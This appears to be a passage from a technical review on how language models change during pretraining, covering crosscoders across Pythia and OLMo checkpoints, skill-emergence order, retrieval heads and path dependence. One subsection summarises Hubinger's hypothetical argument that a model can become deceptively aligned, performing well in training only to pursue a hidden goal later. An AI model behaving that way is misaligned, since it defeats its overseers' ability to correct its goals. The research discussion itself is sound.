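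Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions and can approximately rebuild any activation by adding up a few of them. An SAE normally describes one checkpoint. An SAE trained on another checkpoint lists its entries in a different order and may divide the activations differently, so researchers have to match the entries of the two dictionaries. A crosscoder avoids this matching step by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints.

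### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method to compare layers and models, and it works the same way for checkpoints. The researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations aᶜ, where c is the checkpoint. For each token, the crosscoder combines them into one list, f, with a number for each feature:

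f = ReLU(Σ Eᶜaᶜ + b)

The sum runs over the checkpoints. Eᶜ is a matrix of encoder weights for checkpoint c, b is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, Dᶜ, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

âᶜ = Dᶜf + bᶜ

Training minimises the errors in rebuilding plus a penalty that keeps most of the numbers in f at zero:

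Loss = Σ ‖aᶜ − âᶜ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Dᵢᶜ‖

The decoder vector Dᵢᶜ gives the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and its length, ‖Dᵢᶜ‖, is the decoder norm. Since the activation fᵢ is the same for every checkpoint, only the decoder norm can make a feature stronger at one checkpoint than at another. If the feature is missing from a checkpoint, a long decoder vector there would add errors and raise the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers use the decoder norm as a measure of the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

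The penalty has to include the decoder norm. Otherwise, the crosscoder could lower the penalty by halving fᵢ and doubling Dᵢᶜ, without changing its reconstructions. Lindsey and colleagues sum the norms across sources. The alternative is to join a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise its length. For a feature with a norm of 1 at two checkpoints, the sum is 2 but the joint length is 1.41, so the alternative penalises shared features less. They suggest it only where finding model-specific features is unimportant.

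Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether the decoder norm tracks a feature's strength. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was firing. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms. A large norm is therefore good evidence that a checkpoint's activations contain the information the feature represents, though the model may not use it.

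### Three checkpoints of Pythia 1B

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia 1B, using checkpoints from 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens into the model's training. They chose the checkpoints around the model's rapid early improvement at verb agreement, which levels off by about 4 billion tokens.

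To find out which features matter for agreement, they compared the probabilities of the wrong and right verb:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in m when its activity is set to zero. They estimated these effects from the model's gradients. The relative indirect effect is then each checkpoint's share of the total:

share at c = |IEᶜ| / (|IE¹| + |IE²| + |IE³|)

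One feature fires on the word ending "-ans", as in "vans". Its shares are 0.53 at 1 billion tokens, 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion (they don't sum to 1 because of rounding). Its effect at 4 billion tokens is therefore about 62% of its effect at 1 billion, and by 286 billion it is about 28%. The model relied on this narrow detector early in training and gradually relied on it less.

A separate two-way crosscoder for the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens has a feature with nearly the same description. Its share at the later checkpoint is 0.92, which puts its effect at 128 million tokens at about 9 on the same scale. The full sequence is then roughly 9, 100, 62, 28. Comparing only the checkpoints at 128 million and 286 billion tokens would give the later one a share of 28/37, or 0.76. Bayazit and colleagues assign a feature to the later checkpoint if its share there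 is above 0.7, so the "-ans" detector would count as a late feature even though its effect had fallen by almost three-quarters from its peak.

This calculation is only approximate because it combines results from two dictionaries. As a check, a third crosscoder, for 1 and 4 billion tokens, gives the "-ans" detector a share of 0.37 at 4 billion, close to the 0.38 implied by the three-way shares. The agreement is weaker for a similar "-ists" detector, with a share of 0.37 in the third crosscoder and an implied share of 0.48.

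The next table shows five features from the three-way crosscoder. The last column is calculated from the three shares, leaving out the middle checkpoint.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion | Share at 286 billion, compared only with 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| The singular noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
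| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Comparing the endpoints gives a reasonably accurate picture of "-ans" and prepositions. The detector for "man" looks stable in this comparison, although it had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens. The detector for people seems to have formed late, when in fact its effect had already peaked and then fallen by more than half.

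A comparison of the checkpoints at 1 and 286 billion tokens would miss the multi-word noun detector, because the crosscoder never receives the activations from 4 billion. If neither checkpoint contains the feature, an entry for it would not reduce any error, so training would not favor creating one. The feature's direction might still exist at the endpoints without affecting agreement. The crosscoder could then include it, but because it has no effect at either checkpoint, its share would be undefined (0/0), and it would not be among the ten most influential features that Bayazit and colleagues select and describe.

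In a crosscoder comparing OLMo 1B checkpoints at 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, a detector for regular plural nouns and another for commas before parenthetical clauses also have an effect only at 33 billion. In Pythia, however, most of the influential features are shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so features confined to the middle checkpoint are a minority.

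Bayazit and colleagues also removed the ten most influential features one at a time in their two-way comparisons. For Pythia, the ratio of the resulting damage at the two checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the effect shares and 0.79 with the decoder norms. The shares are therefore a better guide than the norms to what a model uses for a task, but they don't show the direction of an effect. A feature that harms agreement at one checkpoint and helps it by the same amount at another gets equal shares, so the shares would not reveal a reversal like that of the copying heads in Pythia 160M.

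### From word statistics to features

Three checkpoints can only roughly locate a peak. Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and trained crosscoders on middle layers of the 160M and 6.9B models. They found two main groups of features. Features in the first group exist in the untrained network, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. Those in the second begin to form around step 1,000.

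Most features in the later group are present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are concentrated early in training, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 21 of them, or 66%. Most of these features therefore last nearly as long as they could.

The direction of a typical feature before step 1,000 is almost at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it rotates more slowly from then on. Ge and colleagues saw the same change in strength at around step 1,000 in two more Pythia 160M runs with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

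They explain the turning point as a shift from a statistical phase to a feature-learning phase. In the first phase, the model learns how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Its predicted frequencies quickly approach the true ones, and its loss approaches the lowest value achievable with those frequencies alone. To improve further, the model has to use more context, and most features form at this stage. This fits the earlier finding that Pythia's predictions most resemble those of n-gram models around step 1,000.

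A measure of crowding supports the account. For each feature at a given checkpoint, they calculated

dimensionality = ‖Dᵢ‖² / Σ (D̂ᵢ · Dⱼ)²

where D̂ᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features j, including i itself. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and two equally strong features in the same direction score 0.5 each. The total fell before the turning point and then rose to about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia 160M. Ge and colleagues infer that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

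Each feature's effect on behaviour was estimated by multiplying the change in its activity between a correct and an altered sentence by the gradient of the task score. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three of those phrase features were each the largest contributor at different times, which resembles the turnover among attention heads. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted performance on verb agreement, induction and IOI. Keeping only the top features restored performance on verb agreement and induction but not on IOI.

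These features were ranked by average contribution over all 32 checkpoints, which makes short-lived ones less likely to be selected. A feature that contributes 1 unit at a single checkpoint and nothing at the others averages about 0.03, so it ranks below a feature that contributes 0.05 at every checkpoint.

### Crosscoding the output weights

All these measures of a feature's effect on an answer depend on the last step of the model's computation. To score token v as the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state h by a row of output weights, wᵥ:

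score = h · wᵥ

The score can change because h changes, because wᵥ changes, or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the crosscoder to the output weights. Instead of activations on pieces of text, the crosscoder takes each vocabulary token's row of weights at each of 32 checkpoints, so the method needs only the checkpoints and no text.

In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the output weights reorganise most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest reorganisation comes 1% to 3% of the way through, but it isn't clearly distinguishable from chance. Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, also become readable from Pythia's output weights around the time they reorganise. In Pythia 160M, a probe's median accuracy on 35 categories rises from 50% in the untrained network to 87% at the end of training,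 with most of the largest gains between steps 128 and 1,000.

The hidden states encode information before the output weights can use it. At step 512 in Pythia 6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. To test what causes this delay, He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. With faster learning, features in the output weights peaked earlier and the delay was shorter, although the final loss hardly changed.

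This lag makes the Pythia 1B results harder to interpret. The checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is close to step 512, where the reorganisation begins, and the one at 4 billion comes after it. Some features with no measured effect at 1 billion tokens may already have been in the hidden state, but the output weights could not yet turn them into the right verb. The lag cannot explain why an effect disappears between 4 and 286 billion tokens, because the lag is over long before then.

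### Features that only look transient

The sparsity penalty can make a weak feature look absent. Suppose a feature always fires at strength 1 and its true contribution at some checkpoint has length s. The crosscoder will choose the decoder norm d that minimises

(s − d)² + λd

The solution is d = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, true lengths s of 0.9, 3 and 0.9 at three checkpoints give norms d of 0, 2 and 0, so a feature that was present throughout seems to exist only at the middle checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this form. They also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a share of 0.00 can mean a small effect rather than none. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which reduces the shrinkage.

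A crosscoder can also split one lasting feature into several short ones. In Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each appears suddenly and later disappears, and their periods do not overlap. Together they look like one feature whose firing pattern changes slightly during training, although the second would look transient on its own. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 has exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries contain more separate entries for it. Ge and colleagues consider this splitting rare and saw it mainly in features that fire often. They found the related entries by searching for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the same search would be a sensible test for any feature that seems to vanish.

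Some of the features in Pythia 1B may be parts of a single mechanism that the crosscoder split. One detector for regular plural nouns has 99% of its effect at 4 billion tokens, while a detector for plural nouns in technical writing has all of its effect at 286 billion tokens, when the model still makes verbs agree. The model may have replaced one mechanism with another, or the crosscoder may have divided one that changed gradually.

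Rotation alone is less of a problem, because a crosscoder identifies a feature by the text on which it fires and allows its direction to differ at every checkpoint. A method that matches features by direction would count almost every Pythia feature as new after step 1,000. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M and matched features by firing pattern. For about 50 long-lasting features in each model, the firing pattern at step 1,000 was already close to the final one, while the direction was still close to random.

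Matching separate SAEs has its own weakness, because two SAEs can learn different features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed of an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and found that just 30% of the features recurred. They also found that TopK SAEs are especially sensitive to the seed. Stecher and colleagues used TopK SAEs, so some of the births and deaths they count are probably changes in the dictionary rather than in the model.

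A crosscoder removes the need for matching, but it also starts from random weights, so its rarer features may not recur in another run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAE features recurring across seeds carry most of the useful signal. The unstable features matter little individually and tend to respond to rare surface forms of words, but as a group they can still reflect real structure that each SAE divides up differently.

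By this standard, the "-ans" detector is well supported, since similar features appear in three separately trained crosscoders. The multi-word noun detector has less support. Bayazit and colleagues list influential features for the two-way crosscoders that include the 4-billion-token checkpoint, and none has a matching description, although several have no description.

Features found in only one source are also the hardest to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and could not readily interpret most of the features found in only one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that such features tend to fire often and on several unrelated things.

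Some dictionary entries are dead: they never fire on the test text. Pythia 1B's three-way crosscoder has only 19, but OLMo 1B's two-way crosscoder for the checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens has 425. Poor reconstruction is a more serious concern. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The early increases are small partly because the loss was already high. Even so, the crosscoder misses something important at the last checkpoint, and a feature that it fails to reconstruct there would appear to have faded.

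The choice of checkpoints affects some results more than others. Ge and colleagues saw nearly the same overall trends with 16 checkpoints as with 32. He and colleagues found the same period of reorganisation in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. But they classed 24% of Pythia 1B's output features as decaying early in the main dictionary, and only 0.02% in one that left out the checkpoints before step 256.

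Even a feature that exists only in the middle of training may have no effect on the model's predictions there. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) used four methods simpler than a crosscoder to split the activations of seven models into components. Their procedure kept 73% of the components, by weight, when the aim was to rebuild the activations, but only 6.6% when it was to preserve the model's predictions. Showing that a mechanism is transient still requires ablation at all three checkpoints, and the estimated effects in Pythia 1B can be used to choose good candidates for that test.

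## The order in which abilities and circuits appear

Comparing two training endpoints can show that a model learned to turn "run" into both "running" and "RUNNING", but not which it learned first or whether it built the capitalised version from the ordinary one. Intermediate checkpoints can show when each ability appeared. Finding out whether the model built one from the other also requires experiments, because one ability can appear before another without contributing to it.

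### One order across several model families

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that all models learn skills in much the same order during pretraining, with simple skills before the skills composed of them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. In one composite task, the model must translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards.

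They ran the tasks on ten models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 projects, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The LLM360 models are Crystal, whose training data leans towards code, and Amber, whose data leans towards ordinary text. They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a threshold, which is 80% in the main analysis.

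Copying and easy cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to came early in every model. Changing the case of letters came next, then plurals and verb endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks. Liu and colleagues compared the orders in two models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The first row of the table covers 45 pairs of models and the others 36.

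| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints running | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The agreement between models depends heavily on how emergence is defined. If emergence times are roughly normally distributed with no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that about one pair of tasks in five emerges in opposite orders in the two models. At 0.5, about one pair in three does. Liu and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are better than a threshold of 80% of a model's best score, because a weak model whose best score is 10% would pass the relative threshold at 8%, when it can barely do the task.

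Ties may also explain part of the drop. With a fixed threshold, all the tasks that a model never learns share last place, so two models can agree simply because they fail at the same tasks. If neither model learned 30 of 90 tasks, and the other 60 emerged in unrelated orders, the correlation would still be about 0.69. Relative thresholds remove most of these ties, since nearly every task reaches some fraction of its own maximum. But ties can't account for all the agreement, because lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% left fewer tasks in last place and the correlation went up.

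### Composite tasks and their components

The evidence that components come before composites is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. All three involve giving a first letter. In the published example of that component, the input is a whole sentence, while the composites start from a single word, so the component may have been harder than the composites. Liu and colleagues stress that they designed these dependencies into the tasks and that a model may solve the tasks another way.

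Even the 54 regular cases are weak evidence that models assemble composite skills from simple ones. To write "RUNNING", a model has to get both the verb ending and the capitals right. If it gets each right 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right 72% of the time. The two simple tasks have then passed the 80% threshold, but the composite won't pass until each component reaches about 89%. The scoring therefore produces the delay even if the model doesn't have to learn to combine the two skills. A model that learned "RUNNING" separately, as one more word form, would probably also learn it late, because such forms are rarer in text, so the order doesn't show which way the model learned it.

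Liu and colleagues also looked for traces of the order inside the models. They represented each task by a function vector, in most models the average hidden state at the end of prompts that the model answers correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors:

â(t) = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y(t)

Here y(t) lists the other tasks' accuracies at step t, K contains the similarities among those tasks' vectors, k contains their similarities to the held-out task, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the estimate. Across 26 composite tasks, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. In OLMo 2 7B, it was 0.99 for "translate from French and capitalise" but 0.51 for the same task from English into French.

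R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape but the wrong height can still score well. When the prediction used only simple tasks, R² stayed between 0.49 and 0.86, but the average error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The simple tasks therefore predict the shape of a composite task's curve fairly well, but not the accuracy it reaches.

This slightly favours studying single checkpoints, because the internal geometry of a model that can do a task carries some information about when the model learned it. Recovering that information still requires the full learning curves of other tasks. A function vector also requires correct answers, so the method can reconstruct the history of a skill the model has learned but can't forecast when it will learn a new one.

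### From word frequencies to longer sequences

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found a more regular order in how models predict ordinary text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram statistics. The models included Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-2 models trained on a different collection, OpenWebText. They also trained small transformers and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, giving all three the same text at the same steps.

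In every model, the probabilities first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word ones, and so on up to five. The researchers also predicted each model's probabilities from a word's frequency, its five-word statistics and its similarity in meaning to the context. The weight on frequency rose sharply in the first phase of training, then fell in the second as the weight on five-word statistics grew. The weights leveled off in the third phase. When the weight on frequency peaked, these three simple measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

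The timing of the phases was less consistent across models than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model entered them later. The point at which one model enters a phase is therefore a poor guide to when another will, even when both go through the phases in the same order.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself determine the phases. Their evidence on architecture is good, although the Mamba and RWKV models are small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Their evidence on data is weaker, because both collections are English text. The results barely changed when the researchers took the n-gram counts from the collection a model had not been trained on, which makes the finding robust but also suggests that the two collections are too alike to show what very different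 data would do.

### A late rise in retrieval heads

Circuits also appear in an order. In the models Xu studied, induction heads formed well before most attention sinks. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports a much later change in OLMo 2 7B, involving retrieval heads, which copy needed information from far back in the text. To find these heads, Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in a long passage and asked the model for it. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase when the model answered, in more than 10% of the samples.

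Bayram applied this test to 45 checkpoints between 84 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens. The count stayed at about 100 until 2.014 trillion tokens, roughly halfway through pretraining, and then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. It dropped to 112 at one later checkpoint before recovering.

The number of retrieval heads increased late in training, which Bayram describes as their late and abrupt formation. But about 100 already existed at the earliest checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens, so the first ones formed at some unknown point before then. These results come from a single training run.

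The released model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, depending on the run of the test, which is about the number before the rise. Comparing an early checkpoint with the released model would therefore show almost no change. Bayram doesn't explain why the released model has fewer heads. Midtraining, which comes between the last of the 45 checkpoints and the release, may have removed the extra heads, or many of them may have passed the test only narrowly. The test agrees only moderately with a stricter measure of copying (a rank correlation of 0.54).

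Having more retrieval heads does not necessarily make a model better at retrieval. In the released model, zeroing the 87 detected heads cut accuracy on the passphrase task from 100% to zero, while zeroing 87 random heads had no effect. The model therefore needs these heads, but it retrieves perfectly with about as many as it had before their number rose. The additional heads at the plateau are only candidates for a transient mechanism until someone ablates them at a checkpoint from that period.

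### Precedence, dependence and causation

Discussions of training order often run together three claims about an earlier development A and a later one B.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A precedes B | Dates for both in several runs, from checkpoints closer together than the gap | The choice of threshold |
| B needs A | B fails when researchers remove A or stop it from forming | General damage, or other components that compensate |
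| A causes B | B shifts when researchers change only the timing or strength of A | A change that also affects the data or the overall speed of learning |

Which of two abilities appears first can depend on the accuracy threshold used to decide that an ability has appeared. If accuracy on ability A reaches 60% early and then rises slowly, while accuracy on ability B starts rising late but climbs quickly, A comes first at a threshold of 50% and B may come first at 80%.

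Later developments also do not necessarily build on early ones. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neurons that respond to only one class of input. These neurons once seemed a promising way to understand networks, but later research found that they harm performance and are left over from early training.

The claim that one ability or circuit, B, needs another, A, can mean two things. B may use A every time it runs, which researchers can test by ablating A in a model that already has B. Or B may have needed A to form, even if it no longer uses it. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that function-vector heads needed induction heads in this way. Ablating A in the finished model can't test this, so researchers have to intervene on A before B appears and then continue training.

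In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a test of whether a model uses particular heads. In Pythia 14M, some heads began to attend from an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated", just as the model began to tell the two meanings apart. Because the timing could be a coincidence, Trott and a colleague ablated the heads at every checkpoint. This made no difference early in training. Once the model had the ability, ablating these heads did more harm than ablating random ones, though it never removed the ability completely. The result is evidence that the model uses these heads, but it doesn't establish whether the model could have learned to distinguish the meanings without them.

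*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained models without the training targets for one skill, then restored the targets at different checkpoints. Models that got the targets back early still acquired the skill only when their background loss, a measure of general progress, had fallen to a particular level. The median difference from that level was at most 0.04 nats, the unit of loss. In tests on chess, web text and a notation for molecules, a model that had already reached that level without the targets needed 24% to 38% as many tokens to learn the skill as a model starting from scratch. General progress evidently provides much of the preparation for learning the skill, but the experiment doesn't identify any particular earlier ability that the skill depends on.

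A can be necessary for B without causing it, if B also needs examples that arrive much later. A can also speed up B without being necessary. The direct test of causation is to make A appear earlier or later and see whether B shifts too, as researchers have done with grammatical structure. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues did not run this test. They recorded the order in which skills appeared during ordinary pretraining, so their correlations are evidence only that some skills appear before others.

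### Does a stable order mean that the route matters little?

A similar learning order across model families doesn't show that path dependence is low, or that an endpoint comparison loses little by ignoring the course of training, partly because the models share so much data. Pythia, OLMo, Amber and Crystal all learned from large amounts of English text, in which the same words, facts and constructions are common and the same ones are rare. If models simply learn frequent things first, these four will learn in much the same order even if no skill depends on any other.

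Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks actually learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in natural data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other explanations from the literature: "domino" effects, which arise when tasks are unequal or build on one another, and broad training that supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Observing more models train on similar text won't distinguish between these explanations.

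Models can appear to match children's word learning only because both depend on word frequency. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps to predict the age at which children learn them. It did not improve predictions that already accounted for each word's frequency, concreteness and class. In a second test, models trained on individual children's language environments had a small advantage in identifying the words each child could say. Frequency alone did slightly better, and the models' advantage reversed after controlling for it.

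A better test is to change the frequencies and check whether the order stays the same. Dahiya and Blondin's results with small models suggest that it sometimes doesn't, since the early period of harmful copying was no longer visible once IOI-like sentences were common enough in the training text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that rearranging the same data changed a few grammatical abilities but not most of them.

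Models that learn abilities in the same order can also differ internally. Yao and colleagues' ten Pythia 410M runs all learned verb agreement early, but the heads responsible for it changed in different ways from run to run. Even predictions can differ between runs that pass through the same phases. Trott describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) in which the predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds became similar early on, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Models of every size went through the first two phases, but the smaller ones converged less in the last.

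The starting weights can also have a lasting effect when the text stays the same. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logic before giving it 100 billion tokens of web text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, it reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model that began with random weights. Both models trained on the same collection of web text, so how often things appear in it can't explain the difference in timing.

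At the end of training, the two models were almost equally good at predicting text, with perplexities of 11.07 and 11.18 (lower is better). But their middle layers differed, and deleting 40% of the weights reduced average accuracy on the tasks by 14.4% in the logic-trained model and 24.7% in the other. Cheng and colleagues completed only one full run of each kind, so some of the gap may be variation between runs.

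## How early mechanisms shape later ones

Lasting effects like the one Cheng and colleagues found are part of a debate about path dependence, or how much the final model depends on the route training took. If such effects are common, we can learn less about how a dataset affects a model by comparing the two endpoints of a single run.

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe two extremes and stay mostly neutral about which is closer to the truth.

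| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do similar runs end alike? | No, because early circuits vary and strongly affect the result | Yes, whatever order the circuits form in |
| Do early circuits survive? | Yes, and the final model still uses them | Often not, because better circuits replace them |
| Does a half-trained model resemble the final one? | Yes, in its high-level properties | Not reliably, because these can change late |
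| Can a fixed rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", predict the result? | No, the order of learning matters | Yes, at least roughly |

Suppose feature A makes C easier to learn, feature B makes D easier to learn, and a model can have only one of C and D. Whether A or B forms first then determines whether the model learns C or D. But if a later component E replaces whichever one it learned, every run ends the same way, and a researcher who stopped just before E appeared would wrongly conclude that training produces two kinds of model.

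Hebbar and Hubinger suggest several mechanisms for high path dependence. An early feature can remove the pressure to learn another, because training changes weights only where there is error left to reduce. A model may also settle into one of several stable internal schemes, so that further training undoes any small push towards another. They suggest that path dependence could instead be low if a grokking-like transition wipes out early circuits, if a task has only one good scheme, or if many easy routes connect solutions that look different.

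They put consistency over time and consistency between runs on a single scale, assuming that a model with more of one has less of the other, but they leave open whether that is true. In Yao and colleagues' ten Pythia 410M runs, the main heads for verb agreement were consistent neither over time nor between runs, which suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold.

### Why the debate is about goals

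Hebbar and Hubinger's interest in the question comes from AI safety. Researchers might be able to confirm that a half-trained model answers honestly, but only with a method that stops working once the model becomes more capable. If path dependence is high, they have some reason to expect the honesty to last, whereas if it is low, a late reorganisation could remove it. But high path dependence also means that two laboratories with slightly different procedures could end up with models that differ in safety.

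Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) applies the distinction to goals. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because good behaviour helps it reach some other goal later. The argument starts with proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, a game-playing agent meant to learn to collect a coin instead learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end.

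In Hubinger's high-path-dependence scenario, a model ends up with the intended goal if training corrects its proxies for that goal before it learns how its own training works. If the model learns this first, a small change can turn a faulty proxy into a long-term goal. The model then performs well in training as a means to that goal. It would do so whatever the goal was, so the training signal no longer corrects the faulty goal, which becomes permanent.

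For the low-path-dependence case, Hubinger ignores the sequence and compares possible final models by their simplicity and the computation they need. He concludes in both cases that training tends towards deception. The remedies differ, however, because inspecting and correcting early proxies is more useful if they have lasting effects. These arguments are about hypothetical models, and the experiments below don't measure goals.

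### Evidence on both sides

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because networks that grok end up with the exact algorithm whatever they did before. Another reason was work by Mingard and colleagues, which compared the probability that gradient descent finds a particular solution with the probability of getting it by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. The two were similar, which suggests that the path of training has little effect on which solution is found. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post added that induction heads form at around the same point in training in models of many sizes.

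Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, in *Same features, different encodings*, tested the idea more directly by training networks to learn the same task both by grokking and by steady improvement. On all three tasks, which included modular addition and recognising handwritten digits, the two routes led to the same features, but one route could encode them up to ten times as efficiently as the other. Path dependence was therefore low in which features the networks learned, but not in how their weights stored them.

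For the opposite view, Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an early language model, some of which generalised very differently after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) describes a more controlled case, using pairs of small image networks. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, learned two groups of digits in opposite orders, and then trained on the same batches of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, their accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu scored the internal difference as 1 minus the networks' average similarity across two layers, so 0 means a perfect match. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 steps, this score was 0.15 at step 10,000 and 0.19 at the end.

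The lasting difference had little practical effect. The networks disagreed on about 3% of test images, and when Mutlu trained new classifiers on their internal activity, with 500 examples per digit, the classifiers were almost equally accurate. The lasting difference was smaller when Mutlu replaced the usual activation function, which passes no gradient through an inactive neuron, with one that always passes some. This fits the idea that early learning can shut off later learning, though five pairs are too few to confirm or rule it out.

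In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to recognise properly nested brackets. The training examples fit two rules equally well, either checking the nesting or just counting whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but are not properly nested, reveal which rule a model has learned. The 100 models, trained with different seeds and data shuffles, fell into distinct groups, with most counting and some checking the nesting.

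Wang and Murfet then added training strings that they expected to make one rule more complex than the other, as measured by the local learning coefficient. All 100 new models trained with one kind of string learned to count. The other kind raised average accuracy on the revealing strings from 31% to 50%, although it changed the coefficients in an unexpected way. A fixed measure of complexity therefore helped predict how the proportions would shift, as the low-path-dependence view implies. In an individual run on the original data, the seed and the shuffle still determined which rule the model learned.

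Another reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not, and these results support that. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers still have no standard causal method for measuring how much a network's history matters. They can, however, change one mechanism during training and see what happens to the rest.

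### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

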